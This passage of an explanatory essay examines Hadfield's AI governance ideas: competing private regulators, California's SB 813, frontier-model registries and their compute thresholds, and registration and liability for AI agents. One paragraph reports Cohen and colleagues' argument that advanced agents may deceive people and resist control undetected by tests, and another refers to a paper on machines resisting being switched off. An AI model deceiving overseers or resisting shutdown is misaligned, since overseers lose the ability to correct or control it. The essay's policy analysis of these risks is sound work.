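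Hadfield and Clark meant the scheme to be global from the start, and countries could share regulators without sharing rules. In their example, seven regulators oversee face recognition. Three audit training data, three run statistical tests on the results, and one uses panels of people, like juries. Canada licenses all seven, Japan rejects the jury method, and the United Arab Emirates rejects the three regulators that audit only training data. A company that hires a statistical tester can sell in all three countries, although each country may set different targets. A company that prefers the jury must hire a second regulator to sell in Japan, or lobby Japan to accept the method. For comparison, governments tried for twenty years from 1992 to agree on common rules for medical devices, and failed.

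### What competition adds to FINRA

The closest existing institution is probably the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit that regulates thousands of US brokerage firms. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency created after the 1929 crash, supervises it. FINRA shows that a private body can regulate a complicated industry for decades under public supervision.

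However, brokers that deal with the public generally have to join FINRA, and they have no rival to switch to if it becomes slow or expensive. The SEC could not easily close FINRA, because no other body is ready to replace it. With several licensed regulators, a company could leave an inefficient one, and a government could shut down a bad one without leaving its customers unregulated. Competition would also reward a regulator that invented a cheaper or better test. But FINRA's lack of rivals also means that no other regulator can win its members by being lenient, which is an advantage. Its record therefore supports supervised private regulation but is little evidence about competition between regulators.

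### Leniency, capture and measurement

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a regulator could earn an extra $2 million a year by being lenient, and that its licence is worth $20 million. Leniency is profitable unless the government has more than a 10% chance each year of catching the regulator and revoking its licence. Hadfield and Clark rely on this threat and give reasons to think a government could carry it out. The government would watch perhaps five or ten regulators instead of a thousand AI companies. It could compare data from all the regulators, and each regulator would have a reason to report rivals that cheated to win business.

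These reasons are less convincing for frontier models. Only a handful of companies build them, so each would supply a large share of some regulator's income and could threaten to switch to another. Hadfield and Clark concede that two or three companies could hardly sustain a competitive market of regulators. They suggest antitrust law, limits on market share and rules that make switching easier, and they expect a global market to support more regulators. But easier switching would also help a company punish a strict regulator, and a global market would have mostly the same few frontier developers.

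Hadfield and Clark themselves cite two cases in which governments failed to oversee private bodies they relied on. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit rating agencies were protected from liability for their errors and had no formal government oversight. The US aviation regulator let Boeing certify much of its own work and lacked the money to check it properly, and two of Boeing's 737 MAX aircraft crashed. Hadfield and Clark conclude that oversight needs steady funding. Their scheme would use companies' fees to cover part of the cost of regulation, but they accept that it cannot create the political will to regulate.

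A willing government also needs a way to measure how well regulators perform. Cars have accidents often enough for officials to compare the records of several regulators within a few years. A biological attack with a model's help may happen once or never, so the panel of experts would have to judge the red teams' methods instead of their results. Government experts would then need to know which methods work, but the proposal assumes that governments lack this knowledge. Hadfield and Clark accept that governments would still have to hire technical staff, and they expect better measures to come with experience, though experience may not provide them for rare disasters.

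### Paying regulators to look

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) modeled the incentives mathematically in *Both Eyes Open*. In their model, AI companies race in pairs to bring out a new system, and a company that skips safety work moves faster but risks a disaster. A careful regulator spends 1 unit more on staff and tools than a careless one, and catches an unsafe company 60% of the time instead of never. Regulators slow any company they catch to half the speed of a safe one.

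Over time, the companies and regulators copy whichever of their peers do best. The companies see how careful their regulator is before they decide how to behave, so they can learn to behave safely only when it is careful. The table shows what a regulator earns once companies have learned to do this, if the government has 1.2 units to pay out.

| How the government pays | Careful regulator | Careless regulator |
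|---|---|---|
| Everyone gets the same payment | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| A bounty for catching unsafe companies | −1 | 0 |
| Everyone gets a payment, but loses it after missing an unsafe company | 0.2 | 0 |

The bounty fails because a careful regulator deters companies from being reckless and then has nobody to catch. Regulators learn to save money by being less careful, and the companies become reckless again. Only the last scheme, which Bova and colleagues call a vigilant incentive, makes it worthwhile for regulators to be careful, because it also pays them for deterrence. Hadfield and Clark's threat to revoke licences works in a similar way, although their regulators would earn their income from the companies. Bova and colleagues expect companies to pay more to regulators that they think will judge them favourably.

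Even vigilant incentives do not keep every regulator careful. Once companies routinely act safely whatever their regulator does, a regulator can cut its spending without losing the payment, and recklessness eventually returns.

Bova and colleagues also assume that the government discovers every unsafe company that a regulator misses. If it discovered only some of them, a careless regulator would keep some of its payments. With a payment of 1.2, being careful would be more profitable only if the government discovered more than 1/1.2, or 83%, of the misses. A payment of 5 would lower that threshold to 20%, but they found that large payments lead to overregulation, in which regulators slow companies down even where society would gain from faster progress.

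Bova and colleagues then compared the market with a government regulator that is always careful and just as good at detecting unsafe behaviour. Where society wanted companies to be safe, the government stopped unsafe behaviour completely and the market did not. Where the risks were low, the government slowed companies down unnecessarily, while most private regulators stopped investing because they could not earn the payment. They judged the market better overall because nobody knows in advance how risky a new technology is.

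This favours regulatory markets for ordinary products more than for frontier models. Bova and colleagues also found that overregulation is not an important concern when the possible harm to the public is large enough, and avoiding overregulation was the market's advantage in their comparison. The case for a market for the most dangerous systems then depends on Hadfield and Clark's claim that private regulators would be better than a government at finding problems, whereas the comparison assumes that they are equally good.

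### What California enacted

The idea has gained support outside universities. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google who had long wanted to leave AI regulation to industry, called in 2024 for a market in AI testing companies. In recent US bills, the private regulators have become independent verification organizations (IVOs), approved outside bodies that assess AI systems or their developers.

Hadfield has promoted this version herself. *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance*, which she wrote with Andrew Freedman, describes IVOs that compete for licences to check outcomes that government chooses, such as limits on biological risk or harm to children. Freedman runs Fathom, which Hadfield has advised since 2025. Fathom sponsored SB 813, a California bill on IVOs. The legislature passed it on 30 August 2026, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 9 September.

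The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), differs from the original proposal in nearly every important respect:

| | Hadfield and Clark's proposal | SB 813 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must take part | Every company in the regulated field | Nobody |
| Who sets the outcomes | Government | Nobody; each IVO proposes its own measures and methods |
| Who licenses | Government, if a regulator's methods achieve the outcomes | A state agency, if an IVO shows expertise |
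| What good standing brings | Permission to operate | An audit is relevant evidence in court, but does not decide the case |

The state's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria for choosing IVOs and the procedures for suspending them. It must consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The law lists reasons to consider suspending an IVO, including conflicts of interest, false statements and poor cybersecurity. Harm caused by systems the IVO has assessed is not on the list, although the agency could treat such harm as a sign of incompetence. An IVO could therefore keep its status by following sound procedures even if its customers' products did damage, an outcome the original scheme was supposed to prevent.

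The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, in *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, called the result a "voluntary flexible framework". A company that expects a bad report need not ask for one. Hadfield and Freedman recognize that voluntary schemes bind only those who opt in and can weaken support for binding rules. They hope that insurers will charge assessed companies less and that large customers will insist on assessments.

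California adopted only part of the design, as Utah did in its trial of new legal services. The law's passage shows that California's politicians were willing to give private assessors an official role, but it is not evidence that competing regulators make AI safer. The law will provide little such evidence while hiring an IVO is voluntary and the state sets no outcomes to compare. Newsom also signed a companion bill, AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence and integrity, CIO Dive reported.

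An Ohio bill would give companies a stronger reason to volunteer. According to Hadfield and Freedman, a developer that submitted to verification by a licensed IVO would earn a rebuttable presumption that it took reasonable care, which anyone suing it would need evidence to overcome. The presumption would increase demand for IVOs, but it would also make a lenient IVO more valuable to companies and more harmful to the people they injure.

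California's main protection against leniency is that a company's payment to the IVO assessing it must not depend on the result, though the company may pay market rates. The agency must also consider whether the IVO is free from the company's control. These rules stop a company from buying a favourable report outright, but not from hiring the IVO most likely to approve of it or dropping a strict one the following year. A state could prevent that by assigning the assessors itself, but companies would then lose the freedom to choose, and IVOs would no longer have to compete for their business.

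## Registering frontier models and AI agents

In July 2023, four months after OpenAI released GPT-4, *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, 2023) proposed a legal duty to register the most powerful AI models. At the time, governments knew about these models only what their makers chose to tell them, and a government cannot assign a regulator to a model it doesn't know about. Cuéllar is a former justice of the California Supreme Court, and O'Reilly runs a technology publishing company.

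They wanted developers to register any large generative model at least slightly more advanced than GPT-4. A developer would describe the model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities to the government in confidence, but would not have to hand over the model or the data. The model would not have to pass any test or meet any safety standard. It would be illegal for companies, individuals and government offices to deploy or use an unregistered model above the threshold.

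*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024), which Hadfield co-wrote, sets out the practical details. Developers would register a model before releasing it, update the entry twice a year, and pay a share of their annual turnover if they failed to comply. To limit paperwork, related models would be grouped into families. A new version would need a full entry only if its size, training computation or training data exceeded the family's previous maximum by, say, 20%. McKernon and colleagues wanted officials to run the registry themselves so that the government would build up the technical knowledge it lacks.

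### Buyers as enforcers

Fines work only if someone finds the offenders, so Hadfield and her co-authors would also put a duty on buyers. Companies that buy a model's services would have to check its registration or face a penalty, much as American employers must check that a new worker may legally work. A developer that stayed off the registry would lose its business customers, even if it was in a country where it could not be fined. This resembles the boycott in Hadfield's model with Weingast, except that the law would require buyers to take part.

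The same duty gives the government a way to stop a model. Suppose a bank uses a model to answer customers' messages, and the bank's software checks a public list of registered models before each request. Another developer discloses that its model can help design a pathogen, and the registry shows that nobody has tested the bank's model for this. Officials suspend the registration of the bank's model, the next check fails, and the bank has to stop using it. Hadfield calls this an "off-switch", a term from a 2017 paper her son co-wrote about whether a machine would let people turn it off, though her version doesn't depend on the machine's cooperation.

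The duty depends on customers obeying the law. McKernon and colleagues expect it to work best between businesses, and think prosecuting ordinary users would waste public money. Suspending a popular model could also disrupt thousands of businesses at once, which might make officials reluctant to do it.

A larger gap is that a developer using a model only internally has no buyers, so the 2024 report would not require it to register the model. McKernon and colleagues accept that a model could do harm before release, for instance if its developer lost control of it during testing. They chose the later date because earlier registration would require much more from both governments and developers. But developers always use their newest models internally first, so officials would regularly be behind the real frontier.

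### Companies, cars and securities

Hadfield bases her case for registration on historical analogy. She argues that states register whatever they need to tax, regulate or bring to court. Her examples range from the surnames that China's Qin dynasty imposed from the fourth century BC to modern registers of companies, cars, pesticides and securities. She finds it striking that the United States has no such register for AI.

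Securities registration is probably the closest match to Hadfield's registry. A company that offers shares to the public must file information about itself, and the SEC does not judge whether the shares are a good investment. But the filings are public, so investors and journalists can catch a lie, and auditors can check the figures against accounting rules. Only officials would read the entries in Hadfield's registry, and there are no equivalent rules for measuring what a model can do.

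A car's identification number belongs to one physical object, which a researcher can buy and crash-test, but a developer can change an AI model overnight without changing its name. Hadfield notes that outsiders who test a model over the internet may not know which version they are getting. Company registration gives people a name and address to sue. This adds little for models, because AI developers are already registered companies, but it is much more useful for agents.

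Pesticides are an awkward example of registration because the US Environmental Protection Agency "registers" a pesticide only after deciding that it is safe enough to sell, which is really licensing. McKernon and colleagues say that their registry is not meant as a "foot in the door" for excessive regulation, but registers sometimes turn into permit systems. Hadfield takes her main concept, the "legibility" of society to the state, from James Scott's *Seeing Like a State*, a book about government schemes that failed. The history supports her claim that states can't regulate what they can't see, but it gives less reason to expect that they will regulate well once they can see it.

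### Thresholds that age

The 2023 proposal defined its threshold by size and capabilities together, without saying whether a model had to exceed both. The 2024 report gave example figures and required registration if a model met any one of these conditions:

- at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations in training
- at least 10¹⁴ tokens (words or parts of words) of training data
- at least 10¹² parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) active when it runs
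- at least 10²³ operations, if developers trained it mainly on data about a high-risk area such as biological weapons or cyberattacks, or if somebody has shown that it makes such work easier

McKernon and colleagues chose figures just beyond any model released before 2024. They relied mostly on size because they considered existing capability tests inadequate. They also warned that developers would learn to get more from the same computation, so governments would have to keep revising the figures.

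The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 and R1 models with far fewer than 10²⁶ operations. R1, released in January 2025, still did about as well on mathematics and coding tests as OpenAI's o1, one of the leading models of the time. A law whose only threshold was 10²⁶ operations would not have covered either DeepSeek model.

Whether Hadfield's combined test would do better depends on how one reads it. If a model has to be both large and capable, developers can avoid registration by building smaller capable models, so a fixed compute threshold eventually catches too few. If capability alone is enough, a fixed bar just above GPT-4 would catch all the leading models of 2026, but also many that nobody would now call frontier models. Hadfield always expected the threshold to change, but someone has to update it, and a capability threshold also requires tests that officials trust.

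The 10²³ condition is a partial solution. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would have to be registered if somebody had shown that it made cyberattacks easier, but a developer that didn't test for this would have no such evidence.

### Burden, leaks and open weights

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024), which Hadfield also co-wrote, cites a 2024 law review article by Neel Guha and others on the problems of disclosure rules. These include the cost to companies, the effect on how developers design their systems, and the risk that disclosures lead governments to worse decisions. Hadfield cites the same article and accepts that governments must weigh the burden against the benefit. She replies that her list is short and that a well-run company should know these things about its own model anyway.

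This is convincing for size and training data, but less so for safety tests. Kolt and colleagues concede that a duty to disclose test results may deter some developers from testing rigorously, since the results could expose them to lawsuits. They suggest protecting companies from liability arising from their disclosures. Hadfield's registry is especially vulnerable to this problem because it requires no tests, so a developer could truthfully report that it had run none.

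A registry would also attract thieves, because it might hold the locations of data centres, the names of people with access to a model, and test results that show how to misuse the model. McKernon and colleagues would let the public see only whether a model is registered. Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly had originally argued for registration partly because they thought it was not "democratically legitimate" for companies alone to know what they were building, but a confidential registry extends that knowledge only to some officials. Hadfield answers that governments can pass separate laws on public transparency.

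Open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters for anyone to download, are the hardest case because suspending a registration can't recall the copies. Hadfield wrote in her 2026 article that open-weight models were considerably smaller than GPT-4 and so fell below the frontier. That argument relied on size, and open-weight models have long since overtaken GPT-4 in ability. If the threshold were based on capability, their developers would have to register before publishing, which is the last point at which a government could do much. Hadfield leaves open whether a business that runs a downloaded copy for its own purposes should have to check the model's registration.

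### From registration to prohibition

Hadfield also co-authored a stronger proposal with Kolt and colleagues. Developers would report accidents, near misses, dangerous capabilities and planned training runs on an ongoing basis. Commercial details would go only to the government, while information about risks and safeguards would also go to independent experts and to other developers that contribute their own reports. Reporting could be voluntary or compulsory. Governments would learn far more than they would from a registry entry, but developers still wouldn't need permission to proceed.

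*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023), published in *Science* in May 2024, called for registration and incident reporting. It also called for developers of frontier models to prove that their plans kept risks within acceptable limits. For exceptionally capable future systems, it said governments "must be prepared to license" development or halt it.

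Hadfield is also one of 24 listed authors on the white paper *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023). *Frontier AI Regulation* discusses requiring licences to deploy frontier models, and possibly to develop them, but says licensing could be too burdensome for the systems of 2023. A note explains that listed authors do not necessarily endorse every claim, so the paper is weak evidence of her own views on licensing.

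The strongest proposal came in April 2024, also in *Science*. In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) addressed AI systems that plan over long periods and have an incentive to deceive people and resist control. They argued that tests are unlikely to reveal this in a sufficiently capable system, and that governments should therefore forbid developers to build such systems and tightly control the resources needed to build them.

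Yet Hadfield maintains that people can agree to register AI without first settling how dangerous it is. She says the threshold should mark the limit of the government's knowledge, not the point where danger begins. She can fear the worst outcomes from AI and still want a registry that sceptics could accept. But her co-authored work makes it harder to call the registry neutral about danger. The 2024 report's stated goal is to list models that pose a potential risk of significant harm, and its lower threshold for biology and cyberattacks depends on a judgement about which harms matter most. Officials would also have to judge the size of a risk before suspending a model.

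Hadfield expects the registry to supply evidence that helps resolve the debate about risk. If Cohen and colleagues' argument for a ban is right, test results can't supply that evidence for the most dangerous agents, and a registry that begins at release would come too late to prevent anyone from building such an agent.

### What governments did

Governments have adopted parts of the idea:

| Measure | Main coverage | What developers do |
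|---|---|---|
| China's registries, from 2021 | Services that can influence public opinion | File basic details and a self-assessment |
| US executive order, 2023 | Models trained with over 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for mainly biological data | Report training plans, security and test results to the government |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | High-risk uses, and general models trained with over 10²⁵ operations | Register the high-risk systems; notify the European Commission of the models |
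| California's SB 53, 2025 | Models trained with over 10²⁶ operations | Publish safety plans; report serious incidents to the state |
| New York's RAISE Act, 2025 | Frontier models from large developers | Publish safety plans; report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| US access framework, 2026 | The most advanced models | Voluntarily give the government access up to 30 days before release |

The 2023 order came closest to Hadfield's idea of confidential disclosure without a safety standard. But *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung and Korinek, 2024), a Lawfare article with the same title as the white paper, pointed out that it was unclear what the government could do if it learned that a company was about to release a dangerous model. A duty on buyers would have helped. Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly had thought that registration might begin under existing laws, such as those on export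 controls. But President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which shows how easily a register can be undone without a statute behind it.

Statutes in California and New York rely on publication and incident reports, and don't require customers to check anything. The EU Act imposes a limited version of the buyers' duty by barring public authorities from using high-risk systems that are missing from the EU's database. China's rules for chatbots are closer to licensing because services must also meet a security standard.

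### A contract made by an AI agent

Registering a model would not show who is responsible for what it does. Suppose a shop owner tells an AI agent to launch a range of mugs and leaves it to work for a week. The agent emails a pottery, agrees to pay $20,000 for 5,000 mugs with the shop's new logo, and then stops replying. The pottery can't sell the mugs to anyone else and wants to sue.

The pottery can't sue the agent, which is not a legal entity. The obvious defendant is the shop owner, but the pottery may have only an email address for the owner. Hadfield notes that the agents of mid-2025 needed their users to enter a name and card details for each purchase, so somebody was always identifiable. AI companies want to remove that step.

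Even if the pottery has a name, it can start a lawsuit only by delivering legal papers to the right person at the right address. Companies must register someone to accept such papers, and Hadfield wants a similar public record for AI agents. The pottery could then look up the agent's number and find out where to send the papers. If the law also required the pottery to check the record before signing, it would not have dealt with an unregistered agent.

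*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025), which Hadfield co-wrote, describes how this could work. Somebody verifies the owner's identity and then links it to the agent or its actions, much as a licence plate links a car to a person. The number has to belong to an agent instance, the paper's term for the model as set up for one user, with its own memory and tools. Thousands of customers may use the same model, so the pottery could not tell from the model's name which of them had ordered the mugs. If the agent had created a second agent to handle the order, the number could connect the two.

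The owner's name does not have to be public. A trusted intermediary could hold it and release it for a legal claim, as internet providers sometimes do in criminal investigations. This would partly protect people with good reasons for anonymity, such as whistleblowers, but thieves could still steal the records or use the numbers to choose targets.

An agent could also carry certificates, such as one stating that a person reviews its large orders. Chan and colleagues warn that certifiers can be useless or even harmful. Websites with a privacy seal from the certification company TRUSTe turned out to be less trustworthy than websites without one.

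They also wanted a way to link agents to people, but "not necessarily the requirement" to do so. In her 2026 article, Hadfield goes further and argues for a public legal duty, because a private scheme can bind only its members. A customer injured by a shattered mug, for example, would not have joined the scheme.

Registration makes it possible to find a defendant, but it doesn't settle who is liable. A legislature could make the agent's user pay, so that the pottery would claim against the shop owner's assets, or it could make the developer of the underlying model pay. Hadfield sees "a reasonable chance" that neither option will be practical if agents come to run whole businesses, and that agents will need legal personhood, which is the capacity to own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Companies gained this status partly because tracing every deal back to individual investors was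 expensive, and because it seemed unreasonable to hold one person responsible for another's unforeseeable actions.

The agent would then have to pay for the mugs with its own money. If it had only $5,000 and no insurance, the pottery would lose $15,000, and the shop owner might have kept the agent's balance low to limit what the pottery could recover. Hadfield accepts that agents with personhood would need assets or insurance, and suggests that the law could also regulate their relationship with users and developers. The comparison with companies is weaker for punishment. Revoking an agent's registration would achieve little if its owner could immediately start an identical copy under a new number, so the registry would still need to record the owner's identity.

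Private companies were the first to manage AI agents' identities and access. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) lists Microsoft's Entra Agent ID among the services that already do this. But *AI Identity* (2026) found no jurisdiction with a liability framework for autonomous agents, and no federal law on AI identity in the United States. For now, the pottery would have to rely on ordinary contract law and whatever name the agent gave.
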